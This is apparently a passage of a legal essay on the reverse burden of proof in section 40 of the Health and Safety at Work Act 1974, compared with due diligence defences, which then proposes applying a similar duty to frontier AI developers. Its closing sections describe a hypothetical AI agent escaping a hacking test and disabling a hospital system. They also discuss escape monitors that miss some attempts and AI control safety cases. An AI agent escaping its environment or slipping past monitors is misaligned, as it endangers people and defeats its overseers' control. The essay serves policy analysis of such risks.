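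Two American murder cases show what he meant. In Maine, murder required malice, and the law presumed malice unless the accused proved that they had killed in the heat of passion. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1975. New York defined murder as intentional killing and let the accused reduce it to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. The court upheld that law in 1977. Allen argues that although New York left the word "malice" out of its definition, the two laws were the same in substance, because each made the accused prove the fact that separated manslaughter from murder.

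Parliament could redraft the 1974 Act in the same way. Section 2 could say that employers must ensure their employees' safety, and a separate section could give them a defence if they proved that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The evidence at trial and the verdicts would be the same.

Kenneth Campbell argued in a 1987 essay, "Offence and Defence", that the distinction between offences and defences can reflect a real difference in our reasons. On his account, there is always some reason to avoid the conduct an offence describes. Someone with a defence had that reason too, but something else outweighed it. Glover's abortion example, discussed earlier, makes a similar point.

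Campbell's argument fits section 40 quite well. A fire brigade that sends people into burning buildings always has a reason not to expose them to danger, even if it has taken every reasonable precaution. On that view, reasonable practicability looks like a defence, as the majority in *Nimmo* thought.

But this doesn't show who should have to prove it. There is always a reason not to hit people, so self-defence is a defence in Campbell's sense, yet the prosecution must disprove it once there is some evidence of it. Section 40 doesn't depend on the distinction anyway. In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal accepted that the defendant had to disprove part of the offence, but still upheld the burden as proportionate.

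### What is the presumption for?

Critics also disagree about what the presumption of innocence protects. Paul Roberts takes a procedural view, under which the presumption is a rule about trials. On this view, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence, but the law can require the accused to prove a defence. Federico Picinali also defended a procedural view in *Innocence and burdens of proof in English criminal law* (2014).

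This view is easy to apply, but it gives an odd result for section 40. If reasonable practicability is part of the offence, as *Davies* held, section 40 breaches the presumption. Parliament could cure the breach by redrafting the section as described above, without making defendants any better off. Roberts denies that his approach is mechanical, because he expects judges to treat Parliament's wording as strong evidence of what it meant to punish. But he also criticised the judges in *Kebilene* for confusing an offence's definition with the wrong it was aimed at, which leaves judges little room to depart from the wording.

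Picinali has since proposed a version that avoids the problem of labels. The prosecution must prove every fact that makes the accused responsible, wherever it appears in the statute. He bases this on the principle that anyone who wants to change the status quo should have to justify the change. For an accused person, the status quo is being free and unpunished. Section 40 would breach this version however Parliament worded it. Allen objects that the status quo in England already includes reverse burdens, so the principle can't explain what is wrong with them.

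Victor Tadros and Stephen Tierney take a more ambitious view, usually called substantive. They ask whether the law allows a court to convict someone who has not done what the offence was meant to punish. A reverse burden may pass this test, and an offence may fail it even if the prosecution has to prove every element, because its definition may cover more people than it was meant to punish.

Whether section 40 is acceptable under this theory depends on what sections 2 and 3 are for. If they are meant to punish businesses that did less than they reasonably could, section 40 fails, because a jury may convict a business that it thinks might have done everything reasonable. Section 40 passes if they are meant to make businesses show that their work is safe, since that is what it requires and what Parliament would have wanted. The 1974 Act fits either description, so the theory doesn't settle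 the question.

Allen's main criticism is that the theory derives too much from the presumption of innocence. A rule about presuming people innocent of a crime can't easily be used to decide what Parliament should make a crime.

### Should a careful business be able to prove it?

Antony Duff comes closer to the practical justification for section 40. He argues that people who take part in a regulated activity are responsible for taking the required precautions and for making sure they can later show that they took them. A business that keeps no records has failed in the second responsibility, which may be evidence that it also failed in the first.

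Duff would nevertheless require the defendant to produce evidence that raises a reasonable doubt, rather than impose a legal burden. But he would add that normally only proof on the balance of probabilities raises such a doubt. The exception he seems to have had in mind is a careful business that has lost its records through no fault of its own. Allen replies that this is really a legal burden with an exception.

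Even so, the exception could change a verdict. Suppose a fire destroys the warehouse company's office, along with its risk assessments and the surveyor's notes on the yard. Its managers give honest evidence, but the jury still thinks there is a 60% chance that the company could reasonably have done more. The jury has to convict under section 40, but under Duff's rule it could acquit because the company had a good excuse for its lack of proof. Parliament could add an exception like this to section 40 without weakening it much, since few defendants could use it.

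Picinali (2016), in *The Denial of Procedural Safeguards in Trials for Regulatory Offences*, goes further than Duff and suggests that section 40 itself may be justified. He thinks that safeguards such as the presumption of innocence can give way to a regulatory duty, for example when no defendant could reasonably complain about losing the safeguard.

Picinali makes this argument using *Johnstone*, the trade mark case. Traders shouldn't deal in counterfeits, and the obvious way to avoid it is to get reliable information about the goods. Traders who have done so can produce that information at trial, so the burden does them little harm. Those who haven't may struggle to prove a reasonable belief, but they caused the difficulty themselves and are probably guilty anyway. He concludes that the burden makes it easier to convict without causing many more wrongful convictions.

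He puts less weight on the argument that defendants accept the burden by entering a regulated trade. Ordinary people understand rules about what they must or must not do, but a reverse burden is a technical rule about proof. Courts sometimes disagree about whether a statute contains one, as they did in *Johnstone*, so it is hard to say that a trader agreed to it.

His argument from diligence is among the best for section 40. It works well against an employer who never thought about a hazard, because the *Edwards* test required that employer to weigh the risk before the accident.

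Picinali's claim that diligent defendants have little to fear is less true of section 40 than of trade marks. A trader's own records can show what they believed, but the question under section 40 is objective, as the company's barrister pointed out in *AH Ltd*. An employer may have studied five precautions thoroughly, and the prosecution's expert may then suggest a sixth at trial. If the jury can't decide between the experts, the employer loses despite its diligence.

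### A ban on making anyone prove their innocence

Allen would not allow even Picinali's exception. In his 2021 thesis, he argues that the presumption of innocence is both a trial rule and a wider principle about how the state must treat people. He says a court should first ask whether the burden makes the accused disprove an element of the offence. If it doesn't, the court should ask whether the accused could be found guilty because they failed to prove something that bears on guilt. If either answer is yes, he considers the burden unlawful and thinks the court shouldn't weigh it against the public interest.

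Defendants could still bear the burden of proof on points unrelated to innocence, such as a diplomat's claim of immunity from prosecution.

Section 40 fails this test. On the reading in *Davies*, it makes the defendant disprove part of the offence. If the courts instead called reasonable practicability a defence, section 40 would fail on the second question, because a company that did everything reasonably practicable is innocent. The burden would have to become evidential. Allen earlier accepted that regulatory duties could justify a reverse burden, but withdrew that exception in the thesis.

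Allen's rule would make the law much more predictable, because judges would no longer need to weigh a long list of considerations in each case. He also thinks the prosecution could easily have borne the burden in *R v Edwards*, because a witness could have checked the register and told the jury that Edwards had no licence.

That is a fair point about licences, but proving what a chemical company could have done differently is harder. Allen describes a choice between individual rights and state power, which leaves out the workers the 1974 Act protects. Their interests don't automatically justify section 40, but a rule that gives them no weight needs a very strong reason. Allen's reason is that nobody should have to prove their innocence, which is most persuasive when the defendant is a person who could go to prison.

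### The trouble with the word "regulatory"

Courts sometimes justify reverse burdens by saying that an offence is merely regulatory. The company's barrister in *AH Ltd* attacked this reasoning using a 2010 Law Commission consultation paper, *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts*. Picinali also cites the paper, on how hard the term "regulatory" is to define.

People have tried defining regulatory offences as those that are morally neutral, that arise from useful activities, or that a specialist agency usually enforces. Offences under the 1974 Act fit the last two definitions, since running a business is useful and HSE brings most of the prosecutions. They fit the first very badly, because few people would call it morally neutral to leave a worker beside an unguarded machine.

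Picinali's own definition avoids this difficulty. He calls an offence regulatory if committing it breaks a condition for carrying on a particular activity. He gives the example of the 1974 Act, under which you may employ people provided that you look after their safety. The duty not to kill, by contrast, applies to everyone whatever they are doing, but breaking either kind of duty can be seriously wrong.

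Supporters of section 40 can use this to answer the Law Commission's criticism, but they then lose another argument for the reverse burden. The word "regulatory" can identify people who have taken on special duties, as employers have, but it can't also show that a conviction carries little blame. The court in *Davies* implied that it could when it gave weight to the idea that these offences are not truly criminal.

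The legal scholar Ian Dennis proposed in 2005 that if a conviction includes moral criticism of the defendant's conduct, the state should have to justify that criticism, and the defendant should bear only an evidential burden on it. A company convicted under section 3 has, in law, failed to take a precaution it should have taken. That sounds like moral criticism, especially after a death. Dennis allows exceptions, including for people who voluntarily take on regulated activities, so section 40 could still qualify as an exception. But its defenders would need to rely on the arguments from choice and knowledge, because calling the offence regulatory would not be enough.

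### Do companies deserve the same protection?

Many theories of the presumption of innocence are based on respect for human beings. Hamish Stewart, whose work Allen discusses, says that everyone has the right to be presumed innocent simply because they are a person. That reasoning doesn't extend to companies because, as Horder points out, they have no dignity for a reverse burden to offend.

Horder also thinks that critics pay too little attention to who breaks regulatory law. He estimates that perhaps as few as 30 of 440 offences created in 2008 were aimed at private individuals. Prosecutors have particular trouble with large companies when an offence requires intention or some other state of mind, because traditionally they had to find a director who had it. The bigger the company, the less likely any director was to know what had happened. Parliament relaxed that rule for economic crimes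 in 2023, but his explanation of why governments prefer to make companies justify their systems still makes sense.

Horder has shown why the test should be objective, but that doesn't quite justify section 40, which determines who has to prove whether the test was met. Sections 2 and 3 don't require intention, so a prosecutor never has to find a guilty director to convict the company. The prosecution could bear the burden of proving that a guard was reasonably practicable without asking what anyone on the board was thinking.

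A wrong conviction also does harm unrelated to dignity, since employees may lose their jobs and the public may wrongly believe that the company was careless. Horder accepts that burdens on companies have to be fair and proportionate. So a large company has a weak complaint that section 40 is disrespectful, but it can still object that the section makes mistaken convictions more likely.

Another reason for the presumption of innocence is that the state usually has far more power and money than the accused. This reason hardly applies to a multinational, which may have better engineers than HSE and more money to spend on the trial, but it does apply to a roofer with one assistant. Horder says his argument is about medium and large businesses, but section 40 treats the roofer and the multinational alike. English courts have not given companies a weaker presumption, and in *AH Ltd* the Court of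 Appeal applied the same rule to the company and its director.

### Would Parliament choose something harsher?

Abolishing reverse burdens could leave some defendants worse off. The American scholars John Jeffries and Paul Stephan warned in the 1970s that legislatures might respond by returning to older and harsher rules. In English law, strict liability offences don't require the prosecution to prove fault, but many give the accused a defence. If Parliament couldn't make the accused prove that defence, it might remove it altogether.

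Parliament could make the 1974 Act's duties absolute by deleting the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the warehouse example, one jury thought there was a 70% chance that the company could not reasonably have done more. That jury would acquit under section 40 but would have to convict under an absolute duty. Lord Reid made this comparison in *Sweet v Parsley* when he said that a reverse burden would at least be better than punishing blameless people.

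The danger is real, since six of the 39 offences from 1997 that Ashworth examined were strict liability offences with no defence, and some safety duties already apply whether or not compliance is reasonably practicable. But Parliament doesn't always choose the harsher option, and in 2000 it made several terrorism defences evidential. An absolute duty would also make a fire brigade guilty whenever it sent crews into danger, so Parliament would probably have to keep an exception.

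Allen accepts that the worry is legitimate but rejects it as a reason to keep reverse burdens, because he thinks that would mean giving in to a threat. An example from Stewart also suggests a principled reason to resist the comparison. He imagines an offence of possessing any object that could be used as a weapon. He thinks the offence would be far too broad for a liberal state but need not breach the presumption of innocence, because a conviction would accurately describe what the person had done. A conviction that depends on section 40 may be inaccurate, because it records that the company failed to do what was reasonably practicable even though the jury may have had serious doubts about that.

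An absolute duty would therefore make convictions more accurate, but courts would also convict more businesses that had done nothing wrong. Most defendants would still prefer section 40 because it gives them a chance of acquittal.

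## How does section 40 differ from a due diligence defence?

Many strict liability offences have a due diligence defence, which lets the defendant avoid conviction by proving that it took proper care. Like section 40, this defence reverses the burden of proof, and the standard of proof is the same. The two differ in what triggers them and in what the defendant must then prove.

Food law is a typical example. A shop commits an offence if it sells food that is not of the quality the buyer demanded, even if nobody there knew. Under section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, the shop has a defence if it proves that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. Section 20 of the same Act allows a court to convict whoever was at fault, so someone may still be held responsible for the bad food if the shop is not.

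### The washing powder

The leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), arose under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968. In September 1969, a poster in the window of a Tesco supermarket in Northwich offered a shilling off Radiant washing powder. Thomas Coane, a pensioner, could find only full-price packets, and the store charged him the full price. According to the House of Lords' judgment, the reduced-price packets had run out, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones the evening before without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Mr Clement hadn't checked the shelf that morning, but he had written "All special offers O.K." in his record book.

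To defend itself, Tesco had to prove that the offence was due to some outside cause, such as "the act or default of another person", and that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. It had plenty of evidence of diligence. Clement had attended a six-day management course and a half-day course on the 1968 Act. A branch inspector responsible for only six to eight stores visited every week, and an area controller and a regional director supervised the inspector.

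The magistrates thought Tesco had a proper system, but they convicted it because they did not see its own manager as "another person". The House of Lords allowed Tesco's appeal, holding that only those who direct a company, such as its board, count as the company itself. The shop manager took orders from three layers of supervisors, so he was "another person" and his carelessness did not count as Tesco's.

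Lord Reid, who had dissented in *Nimmo*, saw no point in punishing an employer who had done everything possible to prevent an offence. "But if he has done all he can how can he do more?" he asked. Under section 40, a defendant has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

Six weeks later, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained in Parliament that nobody had expected a large company to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister, Nicholas Ridley, replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act (Hansard, 1971). Lord Reid had already considered whether the result favoured big firms over small shopkeepers, and thought it didn't, because Clement was the small shopkeeper's counterpart and prosecutors could have charged him. That is true, but it means the employee risks a conviction while the company that profits from the shop goes free.

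### Why blaming the manager fails under the 1974 Act

British Steel made a similar argument after a section of steel platform fell on a contract worker at its Sheffield plant and killed him. One of its engineers was supervising the job, and the company said its senior management had taken all reasonable care to delegate the work to a competent person. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1994, according to the case digest *Regina v British Steel Plc*. Lord Justice Steyn, who later gave the leading opinion against the reverse burden in *Lambert*, said it would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme" if companies could escape liability because the person at fault was not part of their directing mind.

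*Gateway*, the supermarket lift case, contrasts especially clearly with Tesco. LCCSA's *R v Gateway Foodmarkets Ltd (1996)* notes that the company could be liable even if the failure was not at head office. So although both companies had to prove their defences, a store manager's failure helped Tesco win but led Gateway to lose.

Section 40 is closer to a due diligence defence when the person at fault is a junior worker. In *Nelson Group Services* (1998), one jury had to apply both tests to the same facts. A fitter had disconnected a dangerous gas fire and left the pipe unsealed. Prosecutors charged his employer under section 3 of the 1974 Act and under gas safety regulations, which allowed a defence if the employer had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent the breach. The trial judge told the jury that the two tests were very similar, and the Court of Appeal agreed. It quashed both convictions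 because the judge had let the jury think that the fitter's carelessness was enough to convict his employer.

The same company lost its appeal over a leaking gas cooker in Petersfield, even though the prosecution accepted on appeal that the fitters had proper training, certificates, instructions and equipment. The judge in that trial had explained the burden correctly and the jury had still convicted the company under section 3, so the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. The jury gave no reasons. It may have doubted the company's supervision, which the prosecution's concession didn't cover, or thought that further checks were practicable.

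HTM won its argument about the 1999 regulation because reasonable practicability is not technically a defence. The regulation was partly meant to reverse *Nelson*, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*. It would probably have ruled out a due diligence defence if the 1974 Act had contained one. CMS expected the HTM ruling to change few verdicts, since HSE can usually show that management failed before the employee did.

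### Failing to prevent somebody else's crime

*Nattrass* is one reason large companies were traditionally hard to convict of crimes that require a guilty mind. Parliament has partly avoided the problem by creating offences of failing to prevent a crime. Under these offences, a company is guilty if someone acting for it commits the crime, unless the company proves that it had suitable procedures.

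Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a business commits an offence if a person associated with it bribes somebody to win or keep work for it. The business has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent this. The Ministry of Justice's official guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, describes the defence as a full one "despite a particular case of bribery", though a jury might naturally think that procedures which failed to stop a bribe weren't adequate.

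In 2018, a jury considered the defence in the trial of Skansen, a small company with a single office. Skansen argued that it didn't need a separate anti-bribery policy. According to Travers Smith's *Bribery Update*, the company pointed to its honest culture, financial controls and contract clauses banning bribery. The jury convicted it. No judgment explains what would have been adequate, but the law firm Ashurst took the case as a sign that companies face a "high bar".

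The newest offence of this kind, failure to prevent fraud, came into force on 1 September 2025. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies when an employee, agent or other associate of a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets (Gepps Solicitors). Prosecutors need not show that the directors knew about the fraud (Odysseos, 2024). The organisation must prove that its prevention procedures were reasonable in the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none.

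Both offences apply only to organisations, so nobody can go to prison for them. The fraud offence also does not apply to small firms. Parliament has therefore avoided two of the main objections to section 40, under which a roofer with one assistant can face prison.

As of August 2026, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins knew of no prosecutions for failure to prevent fraud and no deferred prosecution agreements (under which a company avoids trial by paying a penalty and reforming). It is too early to conclude that the offence doesn't work. A similar offence about tax evasion dates from 2017, but the first company charged with it, Bennett Verby, did not appear in the Crown Court until August 2025, and its trial is provisionally set for September 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Prosecutors may also prefer to treat a senior person's crime as the company's own. Clifford Chance (2026) thinks this will often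 be easier, because the prosecution then doesn't have to prove that the crime was meant to benefit the company.

Companies do have guidance on fraud prevention procedures, which the government had to publish. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website describes it as similar in structure to the guidance on bribery and tax evasion. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates major fraud and bribery, also published guidance in late 2025 on how it judges a company's compliance programme, according to Travers Smith's *The Compliance Conundrum*.

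### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the prosecution must prove | What the defendant must prove, on the balance of probabilities | Can an employee's fault excuse the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food Safety Act 1990, section 21 | A food offence, such as selling substandard food | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence | Yes, if the company's own system was sound |
| Trade Descriptions Act 1968, section 24 | A misleading price or description | The same, and that the offence had an outside cause such as another person's fault | Yes, even a store manager's |
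| Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | A bribe by an associate, meant to win or keep business | Adequate procedures to prevent bribery | Only if the procedures were adequate |
| 2023 Act, section 199 | A fraud by an associate, meant to benefit a large organisation or its clients | Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none | Only if the procedures were reasonable |
| 1974 Act, sections 2 and 3, with section 40 | A real risk to someone's health or safety | That doing more was not reasonably practicable | Sometimes, for a worker's isolated lapse, but not for a failure by site management |

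The first four rules apply only if somebody has already broken the law or sold something they shouldn't have, but a risk is enough under the 1974 Act.

The defendant also has to prove something different. Most due diligence defences concern the quality of the company's system, while section 40 concerns what more the company could have done. Lord Diplock said in *Nattrass* that it was reasonable to make the company prove its defence because the facts "lie within his knowledge". That reason suits a defence about training and supervision better than it suits section 40.

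### One bakery, three charges

Suppose a large bakery passes its bread through a metal detector because its cutting blades sometimes shed fragments. The detector keeps stopping the line, so one night the shift manager switches it off. He sends the supermarket that buys the bread a false certificate that every loaf was checked for metal, and pays the supermarket's auditor £500 to stay quiet so that the bakery keeps the contract. A customer then finds metal in a loaf.

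The bakery had trained the manager, checked the detector's logs every week and run serious programmes against fraud and bribery, but it had not fitted a device that stopped the line whenever the detector was off. The device would have cost £60,000 and prevented harm worth £20,000.

Officials would normally use food law for the metal, but section 3 is wide enough to cover customers. These are the likely verdicts on the bakery, with some changes to the facts:

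| Facts | Food Safety Act | Failure to prevent bribery or fraud | Section 3 of the 1974 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Not guilty | Not guilty | **Guilty** |
| No metal got into any loaf | No offence | Not guilty | **Guilty** |
| A machine operator did it all, and the device would have cost £2 million | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The same, but with no procedures against bribery or fraud | Not guilty | **Guilty** | Not guilty |
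| The procedures existed only on paper | **Guilty** | **Guilty** | **Guilty** |

On the original facts, the bakery could lose under section 3 for two reasons. The shift manager ran the detector on its behalf, so under *Gateway* his failure probably counts as the bakery's. A jury might also decide that the device's cost, at three times its benefit, was not grossly disproportionate. A court applying the food defence could more easily decide that a reasonable bakery would have gone without the device. If the device had cost £500, it would have been an obvious precaution under either test, and the bakery would probably have lost on the food charge too.

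The operator's case is easier for the bakery to defend because *Nelson* allows for a worker's isolated lapse and £2 million is a hundred times the benefit. But the bakery's good safety record would not help on the bribery and fraud charges if it had no procedures to prevent those crimes.

### Can a company win with paperwork?

Lord Reid said that magistrates should not accept "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it" as due diligence. Even so, *Nattrass* shows how much good records and a chain of supervisors can help a company's defence. Tesco won even though Clement's entry for the morning of the offence was wrong and he had made his entries for earlier days that week after the customer complained. Tesco's supervisors were supposed to inspect the book containing those entries.

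The defence to the offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud is about procedures, and a company needs to use those procedures as well as write them down. In May 2026 the defence manufacturer Ultra Electronics reached an agreement with the SFO over contracts in Algeria. According to Gordons' *SFO fines a British defence supplier £10m* (2026), the company accepted that it had failed to "have in place and implement" adequate measures.

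Paperwork alone is least useful under section 40, because the jury can also consider what physical precautions the company could have taken. In HSE's *Supermarket prosecution for leaking chiller cabinet*, the company had a clear written procedure for how the manager should deal with a wet floor. An officer found that the chiller had been leaking all morning, and suggested posting a cleaner there and soaking up the water. The company pleaded guilty under workplace regulations whose rule on slippery floors also requires only what is reasonably practicable, and the court fined it £2,500. Such a procedure might even hurt a company that contests the charge, because it shows that the company knew what to do.

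### Which rule gives a regulator more?

Section 40 helps a safety regulator more than the other rules do, because HSE can prosecute before anyone is hurt and without proving that an employee committed a crime, and the company can't simply blame its site manager. To prosecute a company for failing to prevent bribery, the SFO first has to prove that bribery took place. Its investigation of Ultra took eight years, even though the company had reported itself.

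Ultra agreed with the SFO to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and to report for three years on how well its anti-bribery programme works, according to New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026). A fine alone wouldn't have given the SFO those reports. Prosecutors can't make agreements like this for health and safety offences, though HSE can order improvements directly.

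A due diligence defence can also help a regulator find out who was at fault. Under the 1968 Act, a company that blamed somebody else had to give the prosecution, at least seven days before the hearing, any information that might identify that person. Lord Diplock thought that a company unable to do so had shown a defect in its own system. Section 40 has no such requirement, so a company can use it without naming anybody.

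## Could a rule like section 40 be applied to frontier AI developers?

Some developers may already be subject to section 40. Section 3 of the 1974 Act covers every employer, and the Act has no exemption for software. HSE considers that because the Act sets goals without prescribing how to reach them, it applies "regardless of the technology being used". An AI company with staff in London therefore owes the public a duty. If the company were charged with breaching that duty and prosecutors proved a risk, the company would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

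### How far does section 3 reach?

The duty concerns the way an employer conducts its "undertaking", or business, and the courts have read that word widely. In *R v Mara*, reported in 1987, a cleaning company left its machines at a supermarket between visits and let the store's staff use them. A store worker died of an electric shock from a machine with a damaged cable. The Court of Appeal held that leaving the machines there was part of how the company ran its business, even though its own staff were not using them. A developer that lets customers run its models is in a similar position, and testing a model on its own machines is even more clearly part of its business.

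But section 3 only covers risks to health or safety. If an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) steals trade secrets or empties bank accounts, its developer has not broken section 3 unless somebody could get hurt as a result. Cutting off a hospital's records or a town's water would count. Section 6 doesn't fill the gap, because it deals with substances and with "articles" for use at work, which the Act defines in terms of machinery, equipment and appliances. A robot fits that definition, but a model that customers use over the internet probably doesn't.

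Geography is a bigger problem, because the Act extends only to Great Britain, with additions for places such as offshore oil rigs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with London offices. A London office that only sells subscriptions is an employer, but it doesn't train or test the models. A prosecutor could argue that the offence happens wherever people are exposed to the risk, and a court might agree, but the Act is unclear on this point. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety, notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

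Someone also has to enforce the duty. HSE describes its role in AI mainly in terms of workplaces and workplace products, and it is still building its expertise. That focus is a choice about priorities and doesn't change what section 3 means. In England and Wales, the Director of Public Prosecutions can also prosecute or consent to someone else prosecuting. But a prosecutor needs investigators who understand the technology, and most of the government's experts work at AISI, which is not a regulator.

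### A model clause

Parliament could deal with most of these gaps in a short provision. This version keeps the core of section 40 and tries to meet the best objections to it:

1. A frontier AI developer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its training, testing, use and release of models do not expose anyone to a risk of death or serious injury.
2. The duty covers work done in the United Kingdom, and work done elsewhere that endangers people in the United Kingdom.
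3. Before starting the work, the developer must record the dangers and precautions it has considered, and its reasons for rejecting any precaution.
4. If the prosecution proves that a company exposed someone to such a risk, the company must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.
5. If the defendant is an individual, the prosecution must prove that doing more was reasonably practicable.

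Paragraph 2 has a precedent in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, under which a hacker abroad can commit an offence by attacking a computer in Britain. That Act would rarely apply to the developer of an escaped agent, because hacking offences require a guilty mind and the developer usually didn't intend the agent to hack anyone.

A careful company would want the record in paragraph 3 at trial anyway. Paragraph 5 removes the risk that someone goes to prison for failing to prove a point the jury had real doubts about.

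Parliament would also have to define a frontier developer, so that the rule doesn't apply to, say, a student who adapts a free model to suggest recipes. It could use a threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but lets the company argue that its model doesn't. Such a threshold is easy to apply but goes out of date as training methods improve.

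### The agent and the hospital

A developer's laboratory in London tests how well its new model can hack by giving an agent a simulated company network to break into. An engineer has left the test machines connected to the internet. The agent finds the connection, mistakes a real firm's servers for part of the exercise and shuts down the system that a hospital uses for test results and prescriptions. Doctors work from paper for 11 hours. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient with sepsis gets antibiotics four hours late but survives.

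This is not a fanciful scenario, as AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 showed.

Under the model clause, the prosecution first has to prove that the company is a frontier developer, that the test was its work, and that the test exposed patients to a risk of death or serious injury. Investigators would match the commands in the laboratory's logs with the records on the hospital's servers, and a doctor would explain how late results can harm patients. The prosecution wouldn't have to show that the delay harmed the patient with sepsis, because a risk is enough.

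The regulator also would not have to explain why the agent did what it did, just as nobody had to explain why the truck overturned in *Chargot*. This would help even more with AI, because a model's developers may not know why it took a particular step.

The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape. That argument might have worked a few years ago, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists agents breaking out of test environments among the incidents that have already damaged public trust. The developer could also blame the hospital's supplier for using weak passwords. The supplier might face a separate case over its bad security, but the test would still have put the patients in danger.

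The developer must then prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and on these facts it would almost certainly fail. Disconnecting the machines would have cost almost nothing. The jury would be sure of that, so it would convict even if the prosecution had the burden of proof.

The burden of proof matters if the developer was more careful. Suppose the test machines could reach the outside world only through a gateway for software updates, and the agent got through by exploiting a flaw that no human knew about. The developer produces the record it made before the test and a report by an outside firm that tried and failed to break through the gateway. It also produces results from trials in which staff told an agent to escape and the monitoring software stopped 98 of 100 attempts. The prosecution's expert says the developer should have removed the gateway and loaded updates by hand.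 The developer's expert says this would have turned a two-day test into a three-week one, and that no rival laboratory worked that way.

If the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that loading updates by hand was reasonably practicable, it must convict under a rule like section 40, but it would acquit if the developer had only an evidential burden.

The gross disproportion test also weakens the developer's position, because the jury has to weigh the three-week delay against the danger to patients, however long three weeks may feel to a company racing its competitors. The 98% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because two attempts got past the monitor and an agent that staff have told to escape may behave differently from one that gets out while pursuing another goal.

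A lawyer would have a weak argument in comparing the agent to the gas fitter in *Nelson*, whose one careless act did not stop his employer from proving that it had done enough. His employer could say that it had trained a competent person and had good reason to trust him, but the laboratory was running the test because it didn't yet know what the model could do.

Every step of this trial could take place today under sections 3 and 40, because the laboratory, its staff and the patients are all in Britain. The new clause would matter most if the laboratory were in San Francisco. Even then, a conviction would have much less force against a company with no staff, assets or customers in Britain.

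### Who else wants developers to show that they are safe?

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed putting the burden on developers much earlier than a criminal trial. A regulator would choose the kinds of risk and set a limit for each, and a developer would have to show the regulator that its work keeps the risks below those limits. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for losing control of AI systems, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an extreme concentration of power. They attach no time period to these figures. A real rule would need one, since a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year is far stricter than 1 in 100,000 a week.

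The idea comes from other dangerous industries. For instance, the designer of an American nuclear reactor has to show that core damage is expected to happen less than once in 10,000 years.

Wasil and colleagues' test differs from section 40 in what the developer must prove, as well as in timing. Under their test, the developer must show that the risk is below a fixed limit and the activity is therefore safe enough to go ahead, whereas under section 40 it must show that it could not reasonably have done more to reduce the risk. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster remains. It fails Wasil and colleagues' test but has a defence under section 40. Another developer has a risk of 1 in a million but could have halved it for £50. It passes their test but could be convicted under section 40 if the jury thought the risk was real.

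Their test also needs numbers that may not exist. Nuclear engineers can work out how often a pump fails, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems escaping control. Wasil and colleagues would let regulators consider a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with the developer's security, safety culture and emergency plans. They admitted in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would add much to an argument for safety. A regulator could still demand a figure, but it would be more precise than the evidence justified.

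Later work has concentrated on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model, that the model would behave well even if it could cause one, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of the second kind, in which a developer wants to show that an agent working inside the company won't leak sensitive data. A team of testers builds models that deliberately try to leak the data and checks whether the controls catch them. The laboratory in the hospital case would want evidence like this.

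Britain has required safety cases offshore since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The operator of an offshore installation can't start work until the regulator accepts its case.

| Rule | When it applies | What the company must show | Who decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 40 | At a criminal trial | Doing more was not reasonably practicable | Usually a jury | Conviction |
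| Wasil and colleagues | Before development or deployment | Each risk is below a fixed limit | A regulator | It can't go ahead |
| Offshore safety case | Before operations start | It has identified the major hazards and controlled the risks | A regulator | It can't operate |

Parliament could use both approaches. The offshore regulations were made under the 1974 Act, so an operator with an accepted safety case can still face trial under section 2 or 3 and bear the burden of proof. The safety case would then be some of the operator's best evidence, unless the operator had not followed it.

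Two parliamentary committees have also called for new duties on developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026 and found ten gaps in British law. They include the lack of safety evidence before release, weak controls on training and internal use, no power to halt a deployment, and inadequate liability and redress. The gap on internal use is the one relevant to the hospital case, because the developer hadn't released anything. The committee suggests five approaches that may be needed together, including "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm".

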